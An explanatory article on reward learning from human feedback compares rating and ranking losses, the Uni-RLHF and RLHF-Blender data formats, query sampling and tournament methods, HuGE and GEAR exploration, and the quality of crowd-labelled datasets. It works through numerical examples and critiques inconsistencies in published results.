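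The software adds up the predicted rewards over a segment, with later timesteps counting slightly less. It then rescales this total, called the predicted return, so that the lowest return among all rated segments becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the lowest is 100 and the highest is 600, a segment with a return of 500 gets R = 0.8.

Next, the software divides the scale from 0 to 1 into one interval for each rating. With three ratings and equal intervals, "bad" runs from 0 to 1/3, "average" from 1/3 to 2/3, and "good" from 2/3 to 1. Each rating i receives a weight based on the position of R relative to the two ends of its interval:

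weight(i) = exp(−k · (R − lower end) · (R − upper end))

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives P(i), the probability that the person chooses rating i. If R lies inside the interval, one bracket is positive and the other negative. Their product is then negative, the minus sign in front makes the exponent positive, and the rating gets a large weight. The number k stands for how consistently people rate. White and colleagues illustrate the formula with k = 30, which gives these values for R = 0.8:

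| Rating | Interval | Product of the brackets | Weight | Probability | Loss if the person chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 1/3 | 0.373 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 12.07 |
| Average | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.062 | 0.15 | 0.065 | 2.73 |
| Good | 2/3 to 1 | −0.027 | 2.23 | 0.935 | 0.07 |

The loss is again the cross-entropy, which for a single rating is −ln P(i). If the person rated the segment "good", the loss is small and the reward model hardly changes. A rating of "bad" creates a large loss and pushes the predicted return down. With k = 1, the probabilities would be 0.26, 0.35 and 0.39, close to the one-third each that random ratings would give.

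In practice the intervals are rarely equal. White and colleagues place the boundaries so that the number of segments in each interval matches the number the person gave that rating. If someone rates ten segments and calls five bad, three average and two good, the software sorts the ten predicted returns. It puts the first boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. A strict annotator therefore gets a wide interval for "bad" without having to specify how strict they are.

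### Objections to the rating formula

This loss reflects the order of the ratings because the intervals all lie on the same scale. In the table above, a prediction of "good" gives a loss of 2.73 if the person chose "average" and 12.07 if they chose "bad". *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticizes the loss for ignoring the order, but this criticism is too strong for this formula. Ordinary cross-entropy does treat all wrong categories alike, even though on a longer scale a 3 should count as closer to a 4 than to a 1.

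Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that the loss pulls all segments with the same rating towards the middle of their interval and erases real differences between them. White and colleagues also describe the probability as highest in the middle. With equal intervals, this is true for "average" but not for "good", where the formula gives a probability of 0.966 at the middle of the interval and 0.999 at the top. The loss therefore pulls "good" segments towards 1 instead of the middle. Part of the objection still applies, because the loss pulls all these segments towards the same value even if some are much better than others.

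Kharyal and colleagues propose a loss that needs no intervals. The software draws one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and compares each rank with the person's rating. Suppose the ratings are 0, 1 and 2, but the reward model ranks the trajectory rated 0 above the one rated 1, so the ranks are 1, 0 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference, (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. If the order is correct, the loss is zero however far apart the returns are. Training uses smoothed ranks because a small change in the reward usually leaves whole-number ranks unchanged, which gives the network nothing to learn from.

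They prove that the person's true reward function is always among the solutions of this loss, which White and colleagues' loss doesn't guarantee. The proof assumes that the person sorts every trajectory into the right class, so we can conclude little from it about crowd labels.

In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues use a simpler loss, the squared difference between a rating from 1 to 10 and the sum of the predicted rewards. If the sum is 6 and the rating is 8, the loss is 4. This loss treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, which may not be how people use the scale.

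### What a common format can and cannot do

Researchers can apply any of these three losses to the same stored pair of segment and rating. This reuse is the main practical benefit of a feedback encoding. A researcher who invents a better loss can test it on old labels without changing the labelling page or asking anyone to watch the clips again.

However, a common format doesn't make the judgments equally informative. White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues both argue that a comparison conveys only one bit, which is correct for a forced choice between two clips. With "equal" as a third answer, the maximum is 1.58 bits, the same as for a rating with three levels. More importantly, if an annotator rates both clips "bad", the ratings show that neither is worth imitating. A comparison can't show this, because "B is better" could describe two good walks or two falls.

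Ratings also order many pairs of segments at once. Suppose an annotator rates two segments "bad", two "average" and two "good". These six ratings order 12 of the 15 possible pairs. Sorting all six segments by comparison can take ten answers even with the best method, but it also orders the three pairs that the ratings leave tied. White and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may produce a less refined reward for this reason, and they suggest starting with ratings and finishing with comparisons.

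Someone who trains on both types of feedback must decide how much each should count. In the examples so far, a comparison that contradicts the reward model had a loss of 1.31, and a "bad" rating had a loss of 12.07. If the two were added, the rating would contribute about nine times as much, only because of the choice of k. In their RLHF-Blender paper, Metz and colleagues list several options: one reward model with a combined loss, separate reward models combined by voting or a weighted average, or a common formula called reward-rational choice.

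Reward-rational choice, which Jeon and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats all feedback as a choice from a set of options. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula, including the reliability factor β, from two segments to the whole set. For a correction, the options could include every path the robot might have taken, which is usually far too many to sum over. The researcher also needs a value for β, which a storage format can't supply.

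### What the records leave out

Whether a later researcher can estimate reliability depends on what the toolkit saved with each answer. The published descriptions of the formats differ here:

| Information | Uni-RLHF records | RLHF-Blender grammar and text | RLHF-Blender Python example |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person answered | No | Timestamp | Timestamp |
| How long they took | No | Not named | No |
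| Who answered | No | User ID | No field |
| How confident they were | No | Uncertainty, as metadata | Only an "optimality" score for instructions |
| What instructions they saw | No | Not named | No |

The toolkits' databases may contain more than this, and RLHF-Blender's metadata is open-ended, so a careful experimenter could add every missing item. A single timestamp doesn't give the response time, though, because it doesn't show when the clip appeared.

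Different instructions can produce opposite labels for the same pair of clips. The 2017 instructions favoured the walker that moved further to the right, whereas Yuan and colleagues told their Uni-RLHF annotators that a robot about to fall is the worse choice even if it travels further. Careful annotators comparing the fast, stumbling clip A with the slow, steady clip B would answer (1, 0) under the 2017 instructions and (0, 1) under the Uni-RLHF instructions. In a merged dataset, the two answers would look like a disagreement between people, and a reward model would learn that the clips are about equal.

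Annotator identity matters for the rating formula. If one person calls a fifth of the clips good and another calls three fifths good, the software could use their user IDs to fit separate boundaries for each. Without the IDs, it has to fit one set of boundaries to their combined ratings.

Neither format has a field for the rating scale either, so a stored 2 could be the top grade on a scale from 0 to 2 or the middle grade on a scale from 0 to 4. The loss that Kharyal and colleagues propose allows raters to add or merge classes during training, so the meaning of a number could change even within one experiment.

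Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe each judgment as a measurement made in a particular "feedback state", which includes the person's knowledge and exhaustion, the information and controls on the page, and the condition of the agent's model. No toolkit can record all of this, but it could easily save response times and the exact instructions with each answer.

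### Whether anyone adopted the formats

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies feedback along the same six dimensions as RLHF-Blender, or very similar ones: granularity, involvement, arity, abstraction, intent and explicitness. The survey takes these categories from another taxonomy and uses them to organize the literature, not to store data.

The RLHF-Blender team has since revised its scheme. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers for their 2024 framework, which has nine dimensions. Their 2025 experiments draw on the earlier feedback types, but each type has its own training input, and the simulated feedback comes from a new software library.

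Uni-RLHF records a rating as a trajectory paired with a class, the same form as the data that Kharyal and colleagues collected from people in 2026. Both follow White and colleagues, so the match doesn't show that anyone adopted Uni-RLHF's encoding. Even within Uni-RLHF, some record types have seen little use. The Uni-RLHF paper includes instructions for crowdworkers on comparisons, attributes and keypoints, but not on ratings or boxes.

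There is no clear evidence that an outside project has adopted either format, although a laboratory could use one without mentioning it in a paper. RLHF-Blender's documentation lists support for all five of its feedback types, and the code's MIT licence permits reuse. As of November 2025, however, the repository still carried a warning that the software was in "preview mode" and might not run on every system.

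## Choosing what to ask while the agent is learning

An annotator can take a week to label a fixed dataset because the recordings don't change. In online collection the policy keeps changing, so a clip recorded an hour ago may show behaviour that no longer occurs. Answers to old queries remain true but become less useful. For example, early in training an annotator might watch the simulated walker fall over in two ways and prefer the slower fall. Once the walker can take ten steps, that answer hardly helps the reward model distinguish good strides from bad ones.

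People are also much slower than the simulator, as OpenAI's backflip experiment showed. If the software stops the agent until every answer is in, the computer sits idle most of the time. If the agent carries on, it learns from an outdated reward model.

### Training without waiting for answers

Most earlier work alternated between training the agent and collecting labels. Yuan and colleagues considered this too inefficient for practical use and let both run at once in Uni-RLHF's online mode. They tested it by teaching the walker to do front flips, with these settings:

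1. For the first 20,000 timesteps, the agent explores without human input. An automatic reward encourages it to produce varied behaviour, so that the first clips differ enough to be worth comparing.
2. Every 10,000 timesteps, the query sampler draws 20 pairs of segments at random from the replay buffer and adds them to a queue.
3. Annotators answer the queued queries through the web page whenever they like, and the agent keeps training.
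4. After every 50 new answers, the software retrains the reward model.
5. The software then uses the new reward model to recompute the rewards stored in the replay buffer.

Recomputing the stored rewards matters because the agent learns from stored experience as well as new. Suppose the old reward model gave a half-finished flip a reward of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.9. Without recomputation, the agent would learn from both rewards for the same movement.

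The whole experiment used 200 answers, collected in ten batches of 20 queries, and retrained the reward model four times, once per 50 answers. Fifty answers require at least three batches, and the batches are 10,000 timesteps apart, so the agent trains for at least 20,000 timesteps between the first batch and the first reward model that reflects it. Slow annotators make the delay longer. At four seconds per answer, roughly the pace of the 2017 contractors, one person needs 80 seconds for a batch. If the agent completes 10,000 timesteps in less than 80 seconds, the queue grows and the annotator judges increasingly old behaviour. The researcher then has to recruit more people or ask fewer questions.

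Yuan and colleagues report that the walker learned to do several front flips in a row, and they show two examples. They give no success rate and no baseline, such as an agent trained on the same 200 answers with the alternating method. This shows that the loop works with real people, but not that it saves time or that 200 answers are usually enough. OpenAI used 900 queries to teach a backflip, but with a one-legged robot and a different learning algorithm, so the difference can't be attributed to asynchronous collection.

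### Four ways to pick a query

With only 200 answers available, the choice of which pairs to show people may matter a great deal. Uni-RLHF's simplest option is random sampling, which gives every segment the same chance of being chosen. Citing B-Pref, Yuan and colleagues note that random sampling often does about as well as more elaborate rules.

Disagreement sampling uses several reward models trained on the same answers (three in both Uni-RLHF and THEMIS). Their predictions tend to be similar for behaviour that the answers cover and to differ for other behaviour. For each candidate pair, the software calculates each model's probability that the first segment is better, then picks the pairs for which these probabilities vary most.

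Entropy sampling picks the pairs for which the prediction is closest to 50:50. For a predicted probability p, the entropy is −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. The two rules can favour different pairs, as in this invented example with three reward models:

| Pair of clips | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
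| Two almost identical steps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A slow, steady walk and a fast stumble | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.080 | 0.61 |
| A steady walk and a fall | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.33 |

Disagreement sampling selects the second pair, because one model rewards speed, the other two reward stability, and a single answer would show which is right. Entropy sampling selects the first pair, but an annotator would probably call those clips equal. All three models already predict that answer, so collecting it would not improve them. A 50:50 prediction can mean that the reward model lacks data or that the clips are equally good, and its entropy is the same in both cases.

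Near-on-policy sampling, called "schedule" in Uni-RLHF, favours recent segments. If the replay buffer holds 100,000 timesteps and only the last 10,000 resemble what the agent does now, a randomly sampled pair has only a 1% chance of showing current behaviour in both clips. Near-on-policy sampling raises that chance, but it collects less feedback on situations the agent may return to later. It makes sense only in online collection, since a fixed dataset has no current policy.

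Researchers can also add their own rules to either toolkit. THEMIS has one more built-in option, K-centered sampling, which chooses pairs spread across the available behaviour so that annotators don't keep seeing near-identical examples.

### A test with 100 labels

Yuan and colleagues compared three of these rules using real crowd labels, but on fixed datasets and not on an agent in training. Each rule had a budget of 100 comparisons. The random sampler drew all 100 pairs at once. The disagreement and entropy samplers started with 20 random pairs, trained the reward models on the answers, selected 40 more pairs, retrained, and selected the last 40. An offline learning algorithm then trained a policy on the resulting rewards. The normalized scores below are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations:

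| Task | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (medium-replay): a one-legged robot hops forward | 42.8 ± 5.3 | 63.3 ± 8.6 | 44.5 ± 6.8 |
| AntMaze (medium-diverse): a four-legged robot crosses a maze | 47.0 ± 11.9 | 64.4 ± 6.6 | 62.7 ± 7.5 |

On Hopper, disagreement sampling gained about 20 points over random sampling with the same number of answers, and entropy sampling gained almost nothing. The weakness of entropy described above could explain this, but Yuan and colleagues don't test that explanation.

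The AntMaze results need more caution. The random sampler's score and standard deviation, 46.95 ± 11.91, are identical to those in the paper's main results for a different learning algorithm, CQL, on the same task. The entropy sampler's 62.69 ± 7.51 matches the main result for IQL, the algorithm used in the sampler test. Yuan and colleagues say they collected new labels for this test, so two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. They don't explain the matches, which may be copying errors. Until someone repeats the experiment, the Hopper row is the better evidence.

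Three seeds are few, even on Hopper. The description also suggests that each sampler's three runs shared one set of 100 labels. If so, the standard deviations measure how much results vary with training, but not with which 100 pairs the sampler drew.

Disagreement sampling also interrupts the people giving feedback. They have to stop after 20 answers, wait for the reward models to retrain, and come back for the next 40. Yuan and colleagues call the extra burden small. It matters less in online collection, where the software retrains the reward model at intervals anyway.

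### Tournaments between clips

Disagreement sampling scores every pair separately. A tournament instead chooses which clips to compare next based on the results of earlier comparisons. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tests several methods of choosing pairs against the usual combination of random pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula. The best of these methods, Swiss InfoGain, is modeled on the structure of chess tournaments.

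In a Swiss tournament, no clip is eliminated, and each round pairs clips with similar records. With eight clips, the first round has four comparisons, after which winners meet winners and losers meet losers. Three rounds take 12 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. Few of these comparisons have an easily predicted outcome, such as a clean walk against an immediate fall. The method chooses pairs within this structure using "InfoGain", an approximate measure of how much an answer should reduce the remaining uncertainty.

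Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that Swiss InfoGain significantly outperformed all other methods when the number of answers was limited. Even with plenty of answers, they found better alternatives to the Bradley-Terry baseline. Swiss InfoGain looks easiest to apply to a fixed set of clips, since a tournament needs the same clips to appear in several rounds. In online collection, the early clips would be out of date by the final round. Chouliaras and colleagues don't list the method among THEMIS's built-in samplers, so a user would have to add it as a custom rule.

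### Asking a simulated crowd about single actions

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) ask trainers about single actions instead of pairs of segments. A trainer sees what the agent did in a particular state and answers "right" or "wrong". The agent also receives the environment's reward, so the answers speed up learning but don't have to define the task.

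After each episode, the software looks for the actions whose merit is least certain. It estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and treats the estimate as more precise the more often the agent has tried the action. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 10 and 9. After one try each, the uncertainty in each estimate is 5, and the first action has a 56% chance of being the better one. After 100 tries each, the uncertainty shrinks to 0.5 and the chance rises to 92%. The software would prioritize asking about a pair tried once over a pair tried 100 times. It combines the answers with what the agent has learned from the environment, and gives more weight to trainers who seem reliable.

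Erskine and colleagues tested the method on three small games (Taxi, Pacman and Frozen Lake) and on controlling blood glucose in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. They describe the results as preliminary. Agents that received feedback on uncertain actions learned faster in most tasks, and the method beat the baselines on glucose control. The gains were clearest in deterministic environments, where it is easier to tell what the agent doesn't yet know.

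All the trainers in these experiments were simulated, and a previously trained agent supplied the correct answers. This could make active selection look better than it is. The method assumes that each trainer is equally reliable on easy and hard queries, but a real person is likely to make more mistakes on close calls, and a sampler that seeks uncertain queries may select many of these. Yuan and colleagues' test used crowd labels, which include such errors, so their Hopper result is more informative than one would expect from only three seeds.

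### Using people only to guide exploration

Better sampling makes each answer more useful, but a wrong answer still enters the reward model, and the policy then maximizes the faulty reward. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) introduces Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), which avoids this by using human judgments only to decide where the agent should explore, not to train the policy.

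The task must have a goal state, such as a kitchen with a cabinet and a microwave open. Annotators see two states the agent has reached and pick the one closer to the goal. These answers are used to train a network to estimate each state's distance to the goal, again with the Bradley-Terry formula. The software then selects one of the visited states, the "breadcrumb", with probability proportional to exp(−α · distance). The agent returns to that state and tries random actions from there, which may bring it a little closer to the goal.

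The number α sets how much the software relies on the estimates. Suppose the agent has visited three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4. With α = 1, the software selects them with probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. With α = 0, each has a probability of one third and the human answers have no effect. If bad labels swap the first two distances when α = 1, exploration is slower, but the agent still returns to the truly closest state about a quarter of the time.

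The policy learns from the recorded runs through hindsight relabelling. If a robot arm tries to open the microwave but pushes the kettle instead, the run is still a correct example of how to push the kettle. The software relabels the run with the state it reached as its goal, and trains the policy to copy the actions that led there. This step doesn't use people's labels, so a wrong one can't teach the policy a wrong action.

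Torne and colleagues claim that the policy therefore still converges on the best solution when the feedback is wrong or missing. In a test with synthetic labels, the agent needed more timesteps as they added noise but still solved the task. In simulated tests that also used synthetic feedback, HuGE did better than learning a reward model from the same kind of feedback on six tasks, four with robot arms and two in mazes.

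### HuGE with 109 volunteers

In the test with people, 109 volunteers in 13 countries helped a simulated robot open a slider, a microwave and a cabinet. The researchers suggested that each person give 30 answers, which took about two minutes on a phone or computer. Volunteers could also click "I don't know". If nobody answered within 30 seconds, the software skipped the batch and the agent went on training. The volunteers gave 2,678 labels in total, about 25 each.

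The agent learned the task faster than with synthetic labels, which suggests that people noticed something about progress that the simple distance formula didn't capture. It also did better than in a second run with 1,670 labels from four annotators. Both runs requested 20 labels after every 50 trajectories, but the crowd supplied 60% more in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more people. Torne and colleagues conclude only that a wider variety of annotators does no harm.

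The volunteers were unpaid acquaintances of the research team and its collaborators, and 43 of them had a graduate or professional degree. They were not robotics experts, but they had more reason to be careful than strangers paid per answer.

Torne and colleagues also tested how often to ask, using synthetic answers in a simple four-room maze. They varied the gap between batches of queries from 1 to 500 episodes. With more frequent queries, the agent succeeded in fewer timesteps but used more labels in total. They recommend infrequent queries in simulation, where extra episodes are easy to run, and frequent ones on a real robot, where each episode takes time and wears out the machine.

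A real robot arm learned two tasks, each with one annotator and five demonstrations to start from. The first, picking up an object and putting it elsewhere, took about 130 labels. The paper gives the training time as 20 hours in the main text and about 30 in the appendix. The second, drawing the letter U, took 150 labels and six hours.

### Real robots and paid strangers

HuGE needs the robot and its surroundings to be reset after every run. In the pick-and-place experiment, a mechanism pulled the objects back to their corners. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne et al., 2023) presents a successor, GEAR, that removes most of this work. The robot alternates between two goals, the target and its own starting position, so it also practises returning to the start.

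If the robot isn't reset between attempts, it may be unable to get from its current state to the one closest to the goal. GEAR therefore checks how often its data contain a path from the current state to each candidate state. It discards the rarely connected candidates and uses the human answers to choose among the rest. In simulation, again with synthetic answers, this made GEAR more successful than HuGE, which kept selecting unreachable states and got stuck.

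The tests on real robots used annotators from Mechanical Turk:

| Robot and task | Labels | Annotators | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot crosses a living room with obstacles | 453 | 40 | 8 hours |
| Franka arm pushes a bowl across a table | 200 | 22 | 1 hour |

Balsells and colleagues report that both robots learned their tasks. The TurtleBot needed only about one answer per minute from the whole group, so no annotator had to stay at a screen. But both robots started with about ten demonstrations, so the annotators' answers don't fully explain their success. The arm also needed a person to nudge the object out of a corner roughly every half hour.

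Another experiment in the simulated four-room maze compared sources of feedback. One agent learned from 445 labels by 66 Mechanical Turk workers, after a control task had excluded another 12. Others learned from 752 labels by 29 people who were mostly experts in computing or robotics, from 327 labels by one non-expert, and from 341 labels by one expert who knew the project well. Balsells and colleagues found that non-expert feedback did not reduce performance. The question was easy because anyone can see which of two positions is nearer to a target. Expertise may matter more for judging a gait.

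HuGE and GEAR can't replace a reward model for every task, because they learn how to reach a state, not how to move along the way. A front flip, for example, ends in much the same pose as it began, so a picture of the goal wouldn't distinguish a walker that had flipped from one that had stood still.

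## Crowd workers and the datasets they produced

Yuan and colleagues wrote rules for judging the clips in Uni-RLHF, because people may disagree about which of two robots walks better unless someone tells them what to look for. The team paid about 100 people to apply the rules and published their answers.

### Collecting the labels

The workers were 18 to 45 years old and came from a wide range of professions. None had done research in reinforcement learning or robotics. Yuan and colleagues wanted to imitate the cheap, non-expert labelling that a practical application would use. In describing the collection, they don't say what the workers earned or how many answers each gave.

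For a typical comparison task, workers received a description of the agent's goal, a list of rules, and five comparisons that the researchers had answered and explained in detail. For the Atari games, workers also had to play for at least ten minutes before comparing any clips.

Yuan and colleagues checked the labels during collection by including a small validation set that they had answered themselves and discarding labels whose accuracy on it was too low. They also looked for common problems in the incoming labels and improved the task descriptions to prevent them. People who labelled after such a change therefore worked from different instructions than those who labelled before it.

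The description of the filter gives neither the size of the validation set nor the required accuracy, although both affect who gets through. Suppose workers must answer 80% of the validation questions correctly, and for simplicity ignore ties:

| Worker's true accuracy | Chance of passing with 10 questions | Chance of passing with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 53% | 41% |
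| 90% | 93% | 96% |

Ten questions catch nearly everyone who guesses, but about half of the workers who are wrong a quarter of the time would still pass. Doubling the number of questions doesn't help much.

### What the rules decide

The rules for the walker work like a checklist:

1. If one robot walks normally and the other is about to fall or walks abnormally, the normal one is better, whatever the distance.
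2. If both walk normally, the one that moves further is better.
3. If both walk abnormally, the better one is whichever keeps a normal posture for longer or travels further.
4. If these rules don't settle the matter, the worker may answer "equal".

The instructions give "walking on one leg, slipping" as examples of abnormal walking. Workers must judge other cases themselves, such as a robot that leans forward but never stumbles. The third rule doesn't cover cases where one robot stays upright longer but the other gets further. According to the task description, the robot should use as little energy as possible, but none of the rules covers how to judge this from a video.

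The driving rules are more exact. On a straight road, a car that reaches the endpoint beats one that doesn't, as does a car that stays on the road without a collision. Average speed comes next, but only if there is "a difference greater than 3m/s", followed by keeping to the target lane. Workers may answer "equal" if the cars spent about the same time in the target lane and their speeds differed by less than 0.2 m/s.

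These rules still don't cover the case where both cars keep to the lane and one is faster by 1 m/s. The difference is too small for the speed rule and too large for "equal", so the worker has to choose without guidance from the instructions.

How much the worker decides therefore depends on the task:

| Task | Main rule | What the worker has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, Enduro, Qbert | The higher score is better | What to do when neither clip contains a point |
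| Opening a door with a robot hand | The wider opening is better, then the faster one | The angle of the door |
| Driving on a straight road | Safety, then speed, then lane | Small differences in speed |
| Walker | Normal walking, then distance | What counts as abnormal |
| Walker, "humanness" attribute | The more human movement is stronger | Almost everything |

For the three Atari games in the table, a worker who follows the instructions gives the same answers as a scripted teacher whenever the scores differ. For the walker, the answers mostly reflect workers' understanding of what Yuan and colleagues want from a robot. They can't show whether the public would accept a limp from a faster robot, because the first rule already determines the answer.

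Without a shared rubric, one worker might reward distance and another posture, and the reward model would learn a mixture that nobody intended. Labels that follow a rubric can still contain information that the hand-written reward lacks, because people can recognize an abnormal gait more easily than a programmer can define one in a formula. But agreement between workers who follow the same rubric is weak evidence that they want the same thing.

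### The driving test

Yuan and colleagues tested their procedure on a task in which a car turns left at an intersection. The authors first labelled 300 segments themselves. Five crowd workers, according to slides by Yuan and colleagues, then labelled 100 trajectories in each of three settings:

- In the first setting, workers saw only the task description.
- In the second, they also saw the five examples and the explanations.
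- In the third, Yuan and colleagues added the filter.

Both additions improved agreement with the authors' labels, which reached 98% in the final setting.

This figure is high partly because of selection. If four workers agree with the authors 98% of the time and a fifth only 58% of the time, the average is 90%. A filter that removes the fifth worker's labels raises the average to 98%, although nobody has become better at the task. The filter improves the dataset, but a laboratory planning its own collection would need to know how many answers were thrown away, because the laboratory would have to pay for those too.

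The left turn also has some of the clearest rules. A car that finishes beats one that doesn't, a car that avoids a collision beats one that crashes, and otherwise the faster car wins. Workers may answer "equal" only if the difference in speed is below 0.2 m/s. The driving clips in the dataset have 50 timesteps at 15 frames per second, so they last 3.3 seconds. If they play in real time, a difference of 0.2 m/s adds up to only about 70 centimetres. Workers would probably need to see the speeds on screen to apply that limit.

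The test used only five workers and one task, so it can't show how well people agree on walking, where they have to judge what is abnormal. It does suggest that examples are worth preparing, since a researcher can make five in an afternoon and show them to every worker.

### 62,000 judgments

Yuan and colleagues describe their data as more than 15 million steps across 30 tasks. Their table of datasets makes it possible to work out how many judgments this represents. Each task has 2,000 queries, except for the walker task with attribute feedback, which has 4,000:

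| Group | Tasks | Queries | Steps per segment | Steps in both segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah | 9 | 18,000 | 200 | 7.2 million |
| AntMaze | 6 | 12,000 | 200 | 4.8 million |
| Robot hand (Adroit) | 6 | 12,000 | 50 | 1.2 million |
| Driving | 3 | 6,000 | 50 | 0.6 million |
| Atari | 5 | 10,000 | 40 | 0.8 million |
| Walker with attributes | 1 | 4,000 | 200 | 1.6 million |
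| Total | 30 | 62,000 | | 16.2 million |

The total exceeds 15 million steps only if both segments of each pair are counted; counting one segment per pair gives 8.1 million. "15 million steps" therefore measures how much footage people watched, and some steps may be counted more than once because segments can overlap. In their slides, Yuan and colleagues call the data "15 million annotation", which overstates the number of judgments by a factor of about 240.

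Each attribute query asks about five attributes, so the dataset contains more than 62,000 separate answers. If workers answered all five every time, the 4,000 attribute queries produced 20,000 answers, bringing the total to 78,000.

At the listed frame rates, the clips last about 120 hours, or 60 hours if each pair plays side by side. Divided among 100 workers, that is 620 queries and 36 minutes of side-by-side video each. The real workload was larger because the filter discarded some labels and workers needed time to think. Even so, a laboratory with the software and instructions can feasibly collect this many comparisons.

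The dataset is large for the field. It has nearly three times as many comparisons per robotics task as Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, but only about a third as many per Atari game.

### Tasks missing from the table

Yuan and colleagues report 32 tasks instead of 30 on their project website. The extra two may be mazes in which workers marked key moments, because the paper includes instructions for these mazes but omits them from the dataset table.

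A more serious discrepancy concerns the robot hand, which turns a pen, opens a door and uses a hammer. The Adroit benchmark has three collections of recordings for each object, called "human", "cloned" and "expert". Yuan and colleagues report results from crowd labels for all nine combinations of object and collection, but their dataset table lists only the six "human" and "cloned" combinations, as do the headings of the workers' instructions.

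The table may omit three datasets. Alternatively, a reward model may have been trained on labels for other recordings and applied to the expert ones, which would be a different experiment. The three expert tasks have a large effect on the results. For one combination of learning algorithm and reward model, including them raises the average score for the hand from 21 to 49. Until the origin of the labels for these tasks is clear, nobody can fully reproduce that average from the datasets in the table.

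### Smaller sets with expert labels

Kim, Park and colleagues trained agents on real human preferences in 12 tasks for *Preference Transformer* (2023), a year before Uni-RLHF. Four of the tasks were in AntMaze, four involved Hopper or the walker, and four involved a robot arm. Yuan and colleagues describe the data as small batches of expert feedback.

Kim and colleagues needed human labels to test their suspicion that people judging clips are more sensitive to remarkable moments, and that earlier events affect how people judge later ones. The usual formula gives every timestep equal weight. Their reward model instead gives each timestep its own weight and bases its reward on the segment up to that point.

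For example, a clip might contain two good steps with a reward of 1 each and a stumble with a reward of −1. With equal weights of one third, the clip scores 0.33. If the stumble has a weight of 0.6 and each good step 0.2, the clip scores −0.2. A perfect scripted teacher would be a poor test of this idea because it weights all rewards equally.

The eight AntMaze, Hopper and walker tasks also appear in Uni-RLHF, so a researcher could fit a reward model to the expert labels and check how well it predicts the crowd labels for the same task, and vice versa. This would test the crowd on harder judgments than the left turn. But the two groups may have followed different instructions, so poor predictions wouldn't necessarily mean that the crowd made more mistakes.

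Expert labels were still in use in 2025. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) credit Kim and colleagues with making algorithms easier to develop and compare by providing both expert and scripted labels for standard tasks. Rajaram and colleagues tested their method, SARA, on human-labelled data, and added errors to 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels to imitate less careful annotators.

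SARA puts the preferred segments in one group and the rejected ones in another, then learns a numerical summary of the preferred group. A segment earns more reward the closer it is to this summary. One wrong answer puts two segments in the wrong groups, which has little effect if the groups are large. Rajaram and colleagues report stable results with error rates of up to 20%, though all the methods they tested got worse at 40%.

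People probably err most when the options are nearly equal, so a crowd dataset with its mistakes left in would be a more realistic test than one with artificial errors. Uni-RLHF's filter removed many of the labels useful for such a test.

Another way to deal with having few labels is to predict the missing ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) presents a method called DPPO. According to Rajaram and colleagues, DPPO trains a network to predict people's preferences, uses it to label the whole set of recordings, and trains a policy directly on these labels. This produces many more labels from the same human work, but a systematic mistake in the human answers can spread to all the predicted labels.

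### Missing information about the annotators

Anyone who wants to reuse the Uni-RLHF labels should first check the terms and the files. The project website of Yuan and colleagues gives no licence for the data and no download figures, so it is hard to tell from the site whether others may publish a corrected version of the labels or how widely they use them.

Uni-RLHF's record formats don't identify annotators, and it's unclear from the published descriptions of the data whether more than one person answered the same query. If the files contain nothing more, a researcher can train a reward model on them but can't tell which annotators were careless or whether disagreements between annotators follow a pattern.

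Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) note in *Crowd-PrefRL* that existing datasets for studying diverse preferences typically lack the combination of annotator identifiers and several people's answers to the same queries, partly because of the cost. A random number for each worker can link their answers without revealing their name, and it takes almost no space to store.

If Yuan and colleagues had collected three answers to every query, they would have needed 186,000 answers instead of 62,000, or they could have covered only a third of the queries for the same price. Collecting two extra answers for a 5% sample of the queries would have been much cheaper. It would have added 6,200 answers, or 10%, which would be enough to estimate how often workers disagree in each kind of task.

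### Measuring agreement

When several workers label the same query, researchers can estimate how often they make mistakes without an answer key. If two workers each pick the wrong clip 15% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%, so they agree about 75% of the time. Conversely, if workers disagree on a quarter of the queries, each is probably wrong about 15% of the time.

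Rajaram and colleagues cite an observed disagreement rate of 25% as evidence that realistic error rates lie between 5% and 38%. In the simple case above, that disagreement rate would imply an error rate of 15%, well below the 40% in their hardest test.

Agreement rates also need to be compared with chance, since two people who flip coins between two clips agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For 75% agreement this gives (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and for 98% it gives 0.96. If workers can also answer "equal", the chance level depends on how often they do so.

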